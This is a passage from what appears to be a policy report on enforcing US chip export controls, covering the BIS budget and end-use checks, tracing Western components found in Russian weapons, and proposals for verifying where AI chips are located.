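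These figures don't fit a simple version of the argument that BIS neglected shipments in favour of disputes over licences. If it had, its licensing staff should have grown faster than its enforcement staff, but enforcement staff grew faster. Post counts are only a rough guide, though, because they don't show how staff spend their time.

BIS gave 104 of the 182 new posts, or 57%, to a new office that protects US communications and digital technology from foreign adversaries, rather than to either of those jobs. One of the office's rules keeps Chinese and Russian software out of new American cars. This work may be worthwhile, but it does not help find a server missing in Malaysia.

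GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. BIS last made one in 2016, and its budget requests stopped mentioning that plan after fiscal 2017. When GAO asked for the analysis behind a newer staffing estimate, BIS did not supply the model it had used. The high caseloads are good evidence that BIS needs more investigators, but it is hard to say how many.

### Whether the enforcement budget fell

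GAO's figures seem to conflict with the CNAS paper by Grunewald and Fist, which says BIS's enforcement budget "has decreased in real terms over time". The paper puts that budget at $55 million and notes that the profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double it.

The two accounts probably use different budget lines. For fiscal 2024, BIS listed $86.0 million for enforcement and classed $54.7 million of that as defence-related. The smaller figure rounds to the $55 million in the CNAS paper. The smugglers' profits were still about 1.6 times the full enforcement budget.

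The long-term growth reported by GAO and a recent fall in real terms can both be true. The summary of the CNAS paper gives no starting year for the decline. A fall since 2013 is unlikely, because the number of posts in the enforcement unit grew by 44%. But Congress kept BIS's total budget at $191 million from 2023 through 2025, so inflation reduced its value in those years.

The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gave a third account in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). Using BIS figures, they found that funding for its core export-control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. GAO instead started from 2013, when a cancellation of $8.2 million had lowered the budget, and included the new technology office, which received $26 million of the 2023 increase. Subtracting the same amount from the 2024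 total leaves growth of about a third since 2013, after inflation.

The workload grew much faster than that. The Senate investigators reported that exports requiring a BIS licence had risen by about 126% since 2014.

### Budgets for 2026 and 2027

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, or 10.5% of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. But about three months later the administration asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $303 million, the largest increase in its history. Congress provided $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. BIS got 39% of the requested increase, while many members of Congress were calling for tougher chip controls.

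The administration asked for much more for fiscal 2027. In July, agency head Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "our enforcement resources are spread too thin" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The table combines his figures for the enforcement unit with the agency's total budget.

| Fiscal year | All of BIS | Enforcement unit | Enforcement posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
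| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers, who would judge whether seized or exported goods needed a licence and testify in court, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. It also includes $20 million more for BIS investigations that can lead to tariffs. The increase for enforcement is about nine times as large, so policing exports is the priority, at least in the request.

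Both chambers' appropriations committees have backed most or all of the increase. The House committee's bill contains the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*), and the Senate version has $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Neither bill had become law by early December, when the House was considering another extension of the stopgap law that was funding much of the government (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws usually hold agencies close to the previous year's spending, so BIS probably couldn't start filling most of the new posts.

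### How an end-use check works

An officer making an end-use check may visit the final buyer or a distributor that handled the goods. The officer asks whether the company received the item and, if so, tries to establish whether the company still has it, has used it up or has sent it to another country.

BIS then records one of three results. "Favourable" means the officer detected no violation. "Unfavourable" means BIS found a violation or the company gave false information. "Unverified" means BIS couldn't tell, perhaps because the officer couldn't find the company or account for the goods. BIS told the Senate investigators that on average about a quarter of checks end as unfavourable or unverified.

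That doesn't mean a quarter of controlled goods go astray, because BIS directs many of its checks at places or companies it already suspects, which would raise the failure rate. Some unverified companies may have done nothing wrong, and a careful smuggler may pass a check.

After an unfavourable result, BIS puts the company on an internal watch list so that licensing staff examine its future applications more closely. It may also refuse a licence or add the company to the Entity List. Agents from the nearest US field office visit the exporter to find out what it knew. These steps do not recover the goods, but they can make the next shipment harder to arrange.

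#### Few checks before shipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from just over 1,440 in 60 countries the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 of them, or 3%, took place before shipment, when BIS could still stop the goods from leaving. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one advance visit for every 565 applications. At that rate, a firm with an empty registered office, such as New Matrix, could easily get a licence without a visit.

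BIS has good reasons to do most checks after export. Only a later visit can show what happened to the goods, and many exports don't need a licence, so BIS gets no application that would prompt an earlier visit. Advance visits also delay honest buyers. But 54 advance visits seems too few for an agency that licenses chips worth billions of dollars, especially when a short visit might expose a false address.

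#### Few officers abroad

Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks. If there were 12 of them all year, each did an average of about 135, or more than two a week, along with their other work. BIS counts each visit as one check in its annual total, although a visit to a small distributor might take an hour and matching serial numbers in a data centre with thousands of servers would take far longer.

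In December 2024, Senate investigators reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 11 export control officers abroad, in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China. Each officer covers a surrounding region. BIS sends pairs of agents to countries outside these regions, usually for a week, to make 25 to 30 visits. The budget has no separate line for these trips, and BIS could reach each uncovered country only every two or three years.

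BIS had few people near Armenia and Georgia who could carry out checks, even though trade data indicated that checks were needed there. Exports to the two countries from four large US chipmakers nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and by 2023 exports to Armenia were almost 12 times their 2021 level. Public reports had also linked companies in both countries to Russian purchasing. Yet of the 1,304 Russia-related checks BIS made in fiscal 2022 and 2023, five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia.

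Kessler said in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. The 25 may include people other than the officers who make most of the visits, so inspection capacity may not have doubled. If all 65 worked at the 2025 pace, they could make nearly 9,000 checks a year. BIS would probably do better to make fewer visits and spend more time on each large data centre.

### Computer systems from 2006

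More inspectors would help less if BIS couldn't work out where to send them. Its core computer systems date from 2006 and had received little more than patches by August 2024, when the Senate investigators saw them. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company recorded as "Incorporated".

Smugglers who use shell companies benefit from the agency's limited search tools. A simple name search won't find a smuggler's new shell company, so investigators need to look for shared addresses, directors or phone numbers across many files. But their case system couldn't search the text inside documents and didn't accept Excel files. To assemble one complete set of licensing records, several analysts would run overlapping searches and then combine their spreadsheets by hand.

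The other departments that review licences also have trouble getting information. BIS writes reports on whether foreign buyers are trustworthy and keeps them on a classified website that few people outside BIS can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they didn't always know when such a report existed. Reviewers from other agencies sometimes recommended denying a licence just to trigger a formal dispute, because BIS would then share more information.

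BIS estimated that modern systems would cost $25 million a year for four years, or $100 million at once. In its 2025 budget request, it had asked for only $3.5 million to begin broader modernisation. It is unclear how much BIS has replaced since, but a chip registry run on the 2024 software would have had all of these problems.

New software would also create more work. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022) found that BIS analysts were already identifying more than enough companies to keep the agency's inspection staff busy. CSIS therefore recommended adding 48 enforcement posts along with the technology. Without them, better data might mainly lengthen the list of uninspected sites.

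### Powers that BIS did not use

Lack of money explains only part of what the Senate investigators found. BIS could have required semiconductor companies to include particular checks in their compliance programmes, or to submit those programmes for regular review, but it preferred voluntary guidance. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024 it reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies, none of which was among the four chipmakers at the centre of the Senate inquiry.

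BIS could also punish a company for a "knowing" violation if the company was aware of a high probability that its goods would be diverted. That standard suits cases where a seller ignores warning signs, but BIS acknowledged that it had never brought a case on that basis.

BIS argued that cooperation got faster results than writing a rule for every kind of business. The argument has some merit, because a company that trusts BIS may pass on tips that no law requires it to share. But BIS also told the investigators that their requests for records might discourage companies from cooperating. An agency that worries about upsetting the companies it regulates may hesitate to ask them hard questions about where their products went. BIS's reliance on cooperation is better evidence of neglect than the budget figures, because BIS could have required outside audits at relatively little cost to itself.

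### Larger penalties

The Senate investigators complained that BIS had promised in January 2024 to impose bigger fines but announced none in the following 11 months. BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Indictments rose from 112 to 162.

A few cases explain much of the increase. In July 2025 BIS announced a $95 million civil penalty against Cadence Design Systems for supplying chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS described the recipients as critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons. The penalty made up 88% of the year's $108 million in civil penalties. The rest came to about $13 million, compared with a total of $10 million in 2024.

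The second large settlement came in February 2026, so the $324 million doesn't include it. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS said this was the legal maximum, which for large deals is twice the value of the transaction, so the equipment was probably worth about $126 million. Kessler told Congress in July that civil penalties in 2026 had already doubled the 2025 total, which the Applied Materials settlement alone would have been enough to do.

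BIS credits the Trump administration for the change. New leaders may well have pushed for bigger settlements, but BIS officials told the Senate investigators in 2024 that larger fines were coming, so some of the cases settled in 2025 probably started under the previous administration.

Hiring is more direct evidence that enforcement has grown. Congress funded 52 more enforcement posts for 2026 than for 2024, and BIS's annual report describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026. But funded posts can stay empty, as 19 of the 247 enforcement posts were at the end of fiscal 2024.

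### What penalties and case counts leave out

Penalties can rise while BIS catches a smaller share of smuggled goods. Suppose smugglers divert $1 billion of chips in one year and BIS catches 10%, or $100 million. The next year they divert $3 billion and BIS catches 5%, or $150 million. If fines are proportional to the value caught, they rise by half. Conversely, fines would fall if companies became so careful that there was little left to punish.

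The amount BIS collects in penalties also depends on who broke the law. Applied Materials can pay $252 million, but a shell company in Hong Kong may have no assets by the time investigators find it. BIS has said that each of its agents has generated over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. That average includes a $1.19 billion settlement with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In 2024, with about 150 agents, penalties came to only around $107,000 per agent.

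Justifying inspectors by the fines they bring in is risky. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves. He may be right, but an agency under pressure to raise money would have reason to pursue wealthy American companies before foreign resellers. A visit that stops a shipment in time might also bring in no money.

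Case counts are also hard to interpret, because BIS polices much more than technology exports to China. Its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025. The defendants included people who sent guns to Mexico, a man who supplied drones to drug smugglers and another who filed false export papers for stolen cars. A rise in such convictions wouldn't show that BIS was finding more AI chips.

BIS's seizure counts may not be comparable from year to year. BIS reported more than 2,600 seizures in its 2026 budget request, apparently for fiscal 2024, but only 232 for fiscal 2025. The number of shipments it detained stayed at about 700, so a change in how BIS counts seizures seems more likely than a real 90% drop.

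Penalties and convictions also come after the violation, sometimes by years. CNAS (2025) criticised US enforcement for investigating and punishing violations after they happen instead of looking for known smuggling methods in advance. Punishment can still deter other companies, and the Cadence and Applied Materials penalties are large enough for them to notice. But a settlement in 2026 is little help in estimating how many chips smugglers moved that year.

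BIS could learn more by choosing some of its inspections at random. It might draw 100 sites from a list of foreign sites that have received controlled AI chips and try to account for the chips at each one. If 10 sites failed, BIS could estimate with 95% confidence that between 5% and 18% of all listed sites would fail. At the pace of the travelling teams, 100 visits would take about a month, though careful counts would take longer. The result would miss chips that never reached a listed site, but it would give BIS a failure rate that it could compare from year to year and that didn't depend on which companies it already suspected.

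## What Western parts in Russian weapons show about tracing

Investigators in Ukraine find Western chips in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones and work back towards the companies that made them. Unlike inspectors, who start from a list of known buyers, they can start with goods they already know were diverted to a forbidden user.

### From the wreckage to the last known buyer

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, recorded well over 12,000 components in Ukraine in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report written with CAR, describes how field teams photograph the wreckage and enter each part's markings in a database. The markings may include a brand, a model number and a date code that can show whether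 the part predates sanctions. A brand name is weak evidence of where a part came from, because many chip companies use factories in other countries and some parts are counterfeit.

CAR then sends a trace request to ask the manufacturer when it shipped the part, to which distributor and for which customer. CAR sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025. Customs data can sometimes show more of the part's route than the manufacturer's records do.

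In 2024, CAR traced two components from a European company that it had found in the navigation systems of North Korean missiles Russia had fired at Ukraine. The company had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, in consignments sent in December 2017 and April 2021. The records listed three Chinese wholesalers as the end users, although wholesalers normally sell goods on. One of the three had attended trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009. CAR could not document how the components got from the wholesalers to the missile factory.

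Trails often end like this, at a distributor or the company it sold to, because diversion typically happens at that level. Another European manufacturer told CAR that it couldn't trace its parts further because it sold through many distributors, the parts went into all kinds of civilian products, and it had no control over resale online. It also mass-produced the parts without serial numbers, so an investigator could match a part to a production batch but not to a single sale.

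Tracing a part to its batch can be enough to identify the buyer if the whole batch went to one company. CAR traced a Japanese component from an Iranian Shahed drone to a batch sent in 2017 to a Hong Kong company, which was not under sanctions at the time. Investigators have also traced hundreds of component supply chains back to a handful of large distributors. These distributors are an obvious place for officials to start, but the biggest would appear often even if they were no more careless than others, because they sell the most parts.

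### What investigators have found

*Silicon Lifeline*, by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne, was an early survey for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They inspected equipment that Ukrainians had captured or that Russia had fired at Ukraine. They found at least 450 types of foreign electronic component in 27 military systems, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022). About 70% were American. In June 2023 the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, examined 1,057 foreign components and found that two-thirds were American.

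US-owned brands account for a third of the components CAR documented in Russian missiles and drones up to April 2025, a lower share than RUSI and KSE found. But CAR's total includes Russian parts, while RUSI and KSE counted only foreign ones, so the lower share doesn't show that Russia was using fewer American chips.

Date codes on parts are better evidence of change. In August 2024 CAR examined a Kh-69 cruise missile that Russia had built that spring. Of the parts dated 2021, 29% were Russian, compared with 90% of those dated 2023. Russia may have been replacing foreign chips with its own while using up foreign stock it had bought earlier. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports a similar shift in the Iskander ballistic missile, which contained fewer American and European parts in 2025 than in 2022.

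Drones show no such shift. CAR identified the brands of more than 1,400 components from 20 Shahed-type drones, and all but 15 were foreign. Parts can also reach the drones quickly. One Shahed recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made in the second week of January.

Ukrainian officials have published much larger totals, which are harder to check. According to the President of Ukraine's *Over 100,000 Foreign-Made Components Found in the Drones and Missiles* (2025), the 549 missiles and drones that Russia launched on one night in October 2025 contained more than 100,000 foreign parts, or about 180 each. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had received roughly 2.2 million imported electronic components in 2025, enough for only about 22 attacks of that size. Russia may have been using old stock,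 or the two figures may cover different things, but 2.2 million is probably too low to be Russia's total supply.

None of these collections is a random sample, because investigators see only the wreckage they can reach, and some parts burn or break. They show that Western parts still get through, but not what share of shipments the controls stopped.

### How four chipmakers responded

A trace depends on the manufacturer answering. In September 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on four American companies whose chips had often turned up in Russian weapons. The four companies made more than 40% of nearly 2,500 components that investigators had analysed, according to Army Technology. That share partly reflects how widely their chips are used, so their handling of trace requests is a fairer test of how seriously they took the problem.

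| Company | Trace requests received | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | At least 23 | Answered in three to four months, with the distributor and intended user where known |
| Intel | Total unclear | Answered 31, taking between one and 14 months |
| Analog Devices | 20 | No engagement by March 2024 |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 | No answers by July 2024 |

Even when a company answered CAR, the answer could be of little use. When CAR asked Intel about distributors, Intel pointed it to the public list of all its authorised distributors. Analog Devices told the Senate staff that it contacted CAR in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the group. A company has reason to be careful about giving sales records to a private organisation, but Analog Devices could have asked the government about CAR much earlier.

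Texas Instruments also sold chips on its website without requiring buyers to name the end user. When BIS asked the company about a customer who appeared to be helping Russia get chips, it could provide only a ticked box confirming that the purchase wasn't for military use.

The four companies could have found some suspicious buyers themselves. In early 2024 BIS gave them customs data to compare with their own records, and each found risky companies in its distribution chain. Commercial screening services sold similar data, and KSE had used such data for its June 2023 study. AMD later found 11 more possible diverters in a special report run with one of these services. Its compliance chief described "extensive efforts" to prevent diversion (Scurry 2024, *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry*), and AMD did answer trace requests better than the other three. But the Senate staff found that none of the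 four audited its whole export-control programme every year, as BIS recommends, or checked every distributor annually.

### A shared list of goods to watch

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan maintain a Common High Priority List to help companies and customs officers decide what to check. It contains 50 customs codes in four main tiers. The first covers integrated circuits that Russia needs for precision weapons and can't easily make. Lower tiers include other electronics, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools. The list adds no legal restrictions, because other rules already control or sanction the goods on it.

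CAR compared the list with parts from the Kh-69, Shahed-type drones and a North Korean missile, and more than 90% of the parts were on it. This close match is unsurprising because governments drew up the list partly from what investigators had found in Russian weapons.

The list's main weakness is that its codes cover a huge amount of ordinary trade. Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods between January and October 2023, in more than 800,000 transactions averaging at most $11,000 each. Many of the simpler items also come from countries that don't apply the list. Hayes therefore recommends controls based on how a buyer will use an item. An exporter would need a licence if it had reason to suspect a forbidden use. These controls could cover goods that aren't on any control list, including parts governments haven't thought to list, but they wouldn't bind a factory in a country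 outside the coalition.

### What the controls changed

#### Volume

KSE's estimates of how much Russia's imports fell vary widely. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) used customs data to study goods needed on the battlefield. Before the sanctions, Russia imported about $1.04 billion of these goods a month. Imports fell to $565 million a month in the first six months after the sanctions, then returned to roughly their old level in the next six. They averaged $932 million a month in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the pre-sanctions level.

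*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, April 2026) reported that the value of Russia's imports of high-priority goods had been down by more than half for an extended period. But the data came from Russia's trading partners, because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures. Those countries have reason to hide sales that might bring US sanctions. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of the goods in 2023, doesn't report product-level figures at all. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts imports, so the real fall was probably smaller.

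Russia replaced some Western goods much more easily than others. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) compared import volumes in 2021 and 2023 and found that countries without sanctions on Russia had fully made up for the lost Western supply in 73% of the product categories on the high-priority list, including bearings. Integrated circuits were harder to replace, according to KSE. Hong Kong became Russia's largest supplier of those in the list's top tier, but its sales barely matched what the Netherlands alone had once provided.

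#### Price

Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices to Russia for export-controlled goods by 87% on average, while other customers paid only 9% more for similar goods. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) took these figures from a study by a Bank of Finland institute. Emlinger and Lefebvre found a 122% rise for strategic goods and concluded that import prices rose mainly because exporters increased their profit margins.

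*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, July 2026) reports that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more than China's other customers paid. Russia already paid extra in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the goods or ordered less at a time, so sanctions don't explain the whole gap. Russia's premium across all its suppliers, measured against world prices, was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. These results depend heavily on how researchers treat extreme prices and combine different goods.

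Higher prices can hide a fall in volume. If Russia spent 10% less on goods whose price had risen by 87%, it would get about half as many as before. The actual loss was probably smaller for most products, because Emlinger and Lefebvre found that many categories had recovered in volume.

#### Delay

There is little evidence on how long controls delay supply. The drop in imports in 2022 suggests that they disrupted it for about six months, until Russian companies found new sellers. Russia had also prepared for the disruption. Its imports of top-tier chips from the Netherlands jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, two months before the invasion. The Shahed's converter reached the battlefield within 15 weeks of manufacture, but it was a Chinese part in an Iranian-made drone, so it is weak evidence of how long a Western chip takes to reach a Russian factory.

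#### Routes

Direct sales to Russia from sanctioning countries almost disappeared. China's share of Russia's high-priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to at least 75%. Hong Kong took over the lost trade in processors and some other chips. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of these chips are still Western-made.

Smaller routes opened too. The four companies in the Senate inquiry exported more than 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021. The 2021 figure must have been very low, but an increase that large should have been easy for the companies to notice.

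Some routes also closed quickly. India's monthly exports to Russia of one group of high-priority electronics never exceeded about $10 million in 2023, but reached $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they risked sanctions for handling such trade. By September exports had fallen to $7 million. Banks process payments for many sellers, so pressure on them can close a route without officials having to find each shipment.

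### Whether leakage means failure

Critics argue that closing one supply route achieves little if Russia can open another within months. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which each new restriction leads to workarounds, such as re-exports through other countries and false claims that goods are only passing through Russia. The rising number of drone attacks seems to support the critics, since weapons production has evidently grown despite controls meant to limit it.

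Emlinger and Lefebvre reply that sanctions by only some countries can't reasonably aim to stop all imports. They argue that sanctions impose costs on Russia through higher prices and may also force it to accept lower-quality goods. Money that Russia spends on Chinese exporters' profit margins can't pay for more weapons. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that import prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that hadn't imposed sanctions. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) adds that sanctions alone are not enough and that Ukraine still needs money and equipment.

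Higher prices matter more for some items than for others. Suppose a drone contains 100 two-dollar chips and Russia pays four times the normal price. The chips then cost $800 instead of $200, which is unlikely to stop anyone building the drone. The same premium on a $500,000 machine tool adds $1.5 million, and Russia has few alternatives to Chinese machines. Yet although the controls made this equipment much more expensive, machine tools and their components are the only tier in which Russia has increased its imports since the controls began.

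The case for controls is therefore strongest for top-tier chips, where prices rose and supply seems to have stayed below its old level. It is weaker for bearings and other goods that many countries make. The switch to Russian chips may mean the controls worked, but UNITED24 Media's source said that Russian and Belarusian chips, though poor in quality, had not visibly affected the Iskander's performance.

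### What carries over to AI chips

The most useful lesson for AI chips is that records need to extend past the first few buyers. Nvidia and Texas Instruments know their direct customers, but diversion in both trades often happens further down the chain. A manufacturer's records also help only if it answers trace requests quickly. BIS could set a deadline for those answers and require distributors to record the next buyer's name. Investigators could then look for intermediaries that appear in many cases, as CAR did.

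Tracing should be easier for AI chips, because there are fewer sellers and the chips cost enough to justify a registry. Servers have serial numbers, so investigators could trace a single recovered machine to a particular order rather than to a batch that went to dozens of customers.

The higher price of AI chips also makes partial enforcement more valuable. Suppose inspectors stop nine out of ten smuggled parts, and the buyer pays for the lost ones. To receive a million two-dollar chips, a drone maker would have to order ten million and pay $20 million instead of $2 million. A Chinese company that wanted 100,000 AI chips at $50,000 each would have to order a million and pay $50 billion instead of $5 billion. That order would be far larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and sellers would probably notice it.

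However, the chip controls on China have done less well than the sanctions on Russia when judged by how much they raise prices, the test that defenders of those sanctions use. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Chinese buyers paid about twice the normal price for smuggled chips, a smaller percentage mark-up than Russia pays China for high-priority goods.

Stopping diversion early matters more for AI chips than for missile parts. A missile destroys its chips when it explodes, so Russia has to keep buying more, and blocking a supply route soon affects production. An AI chip can run for years, even if the smuggler who supplied it is imprisoned, so a fall in new smuggling wouldn't remove the computing power already in China.

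The biggest obstacle to tracing smuggled AI chips is that investigators rarely get to examine one. A diverted Nvidia server may sit in a locked data centre in China for its whole working life. If investigators could read its serial number, they could identify the original buyer within minutes.

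## Whether a chip can prove where it is

Investigators usually can't enter a data centre in China to read a serial number, but a chip that is running and online could respond to a message from outside. The response time limits how far the chip can be from the sender. Small tests suggest the idea works, but it is less clear how well it would work against an owner who wants to hide a chip, or how much the Chip Security Act would rely on it.

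### Turning a reply time into a distance

Delay-based location verification uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, an owner can't replay an old answer.

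No signal travels faster than light, and this one has to go out and come back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request is sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal must travel there and back and can't go faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of light speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer because it holds regardless of what equipment the signal passes through.

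Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply would rule Shenzhen out. A 40-millisecond reply would reveal much less, because it could come from a chip in the next building with a slow connection or from one up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes Beijing.

A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is near, but a slow one can't prove that it is far away, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign its answer all add delay. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, which removes the delay from temporary congestion but not from indirect routes. Some honest owners will keep failing, so a failed test is a reason to ask questions rather than evidence of smuggling.

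*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this kind of test as highly feasible but fairly imprecise. Knowing which country a chip is in is often enough for export controls, but this is harder to determine near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need to receive the chip's answer in under a millisecond to rule China out.

### Combining several servers

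Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle on the map, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If two servers are 1,500 km apart and the chip is within 1,000 km of each, the overlap is about a seventh of the area of either circle.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tried this with a rented cloud machine containing AI chips. The researchers checked its reply times against 11 false locations around the world, and the times ruled out nine of them and were consistent with the true site. One of the 169 measuring points that got a reply recorded an impossibly short time, apparently because its operator had registered it in the wrong place, and the method discarded it. A single measuring point with a wrong address could have misled the researchers. The test timed replies from the machine's network connection, not signed answers from a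 chip, so it supports the distance calculation more than the whole system.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another method, in which a computer estimates the chip's most likely position from all the delays. This may be more precise than overlapping circles, but it depends on assumptions about typical network speeds. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could mislead the test with unusual network routes, or an attacker could take over a landmark server. They recommend registering each chip at a specific site and placing many servers near countries where diversion is most likely. Nearby servers would let inspectors rely on the light-speed limit, which no network route can exceed.

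### Keeping the key inside the chip

The test locates a chip's key, which may not be where the chip is. If someone copied the key to a machine in Malaysia, that machine could answer while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its current key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone holding the hardware. A smuggler would have the hardware and plenty of time to attack it. But each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. That might deter a small reseller more than a government.

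*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments should ask for hardware that reveals tampering, rather than hardware nobody can break into. That is a more realistic aim, but it only helps if someone can check the chip for signs of tampering, even when it is in Shenzhen.

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a "fingerprint" based on tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to read a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. The manufacturer would record each chip's results before selling it. A server could later make the chip repeat the race with new settings.

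The program was tested on 24 Nvidia H200s, with 480 runs in total. It matched a single new result to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and it was right every time when given the better of two results.

Those results are promising, but they come from only 24 chips, and millions are in use. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to check whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel or change temperature. Timing could be a bigger problem, so for now the method is better at identifying a chip than at locating it. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to reach a chip 2,900 km away by fibre and return.

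### What companies have built

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the delay test has worked on Nvidia H100s. The prototype shows that an existing AI chip can take part in the test, but not that the test would work for millions of chips or against owners who had months to defeat it.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, citing two sources who spoke to Reuters. If the sources are right, location tracking already works across a large company's data centres. But Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings, which makes its job much easier than that of a government checking chips held by someone else.

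Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is closer to what a government would need. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026, as Pinkston (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring*. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. On Nvidia's dashboard, the customer can view its chips by site, along with errors and unusual temperatures or power use. The program is free, and Nvidia has published its code, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia has said that the service contains no hardware tracking or kill switches, according to an earlier Converge Digest article, *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*.

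Accounts of how the software finds a chip's location differ. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* says it uses network data and system settings. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a test based on communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The test will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. A location taken from system settings may only repeat what the owner entered, while a delay test would check that location. It is unclear whether the version released in May includes the delay test.

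In either case, the software is voluntary, so a smuggler can leave it off. Nvidia can't treat a chip that doesn't report as suspicious, because honest customers are also free to ignore the software. If reporting were compulsory, a chip that never reported would stand out.

### What is still only a proposal

A compulsory system would need a software update for the chips and a network of landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. If a million chips took part, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year, excluding the cost of following up failed location checks. If 1% of the chips failed, officials would have 10,000 chips to follow up, and BIS completed only 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025. Many of those chips would probably be at the same sites, so officials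 would need fewer visits.

Estimates of how long this would take also vary. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is realistic. Their estimate is more recent and considers Nvidia's work, but they assume that manufacturers can update existing chips instead of designing new ones.

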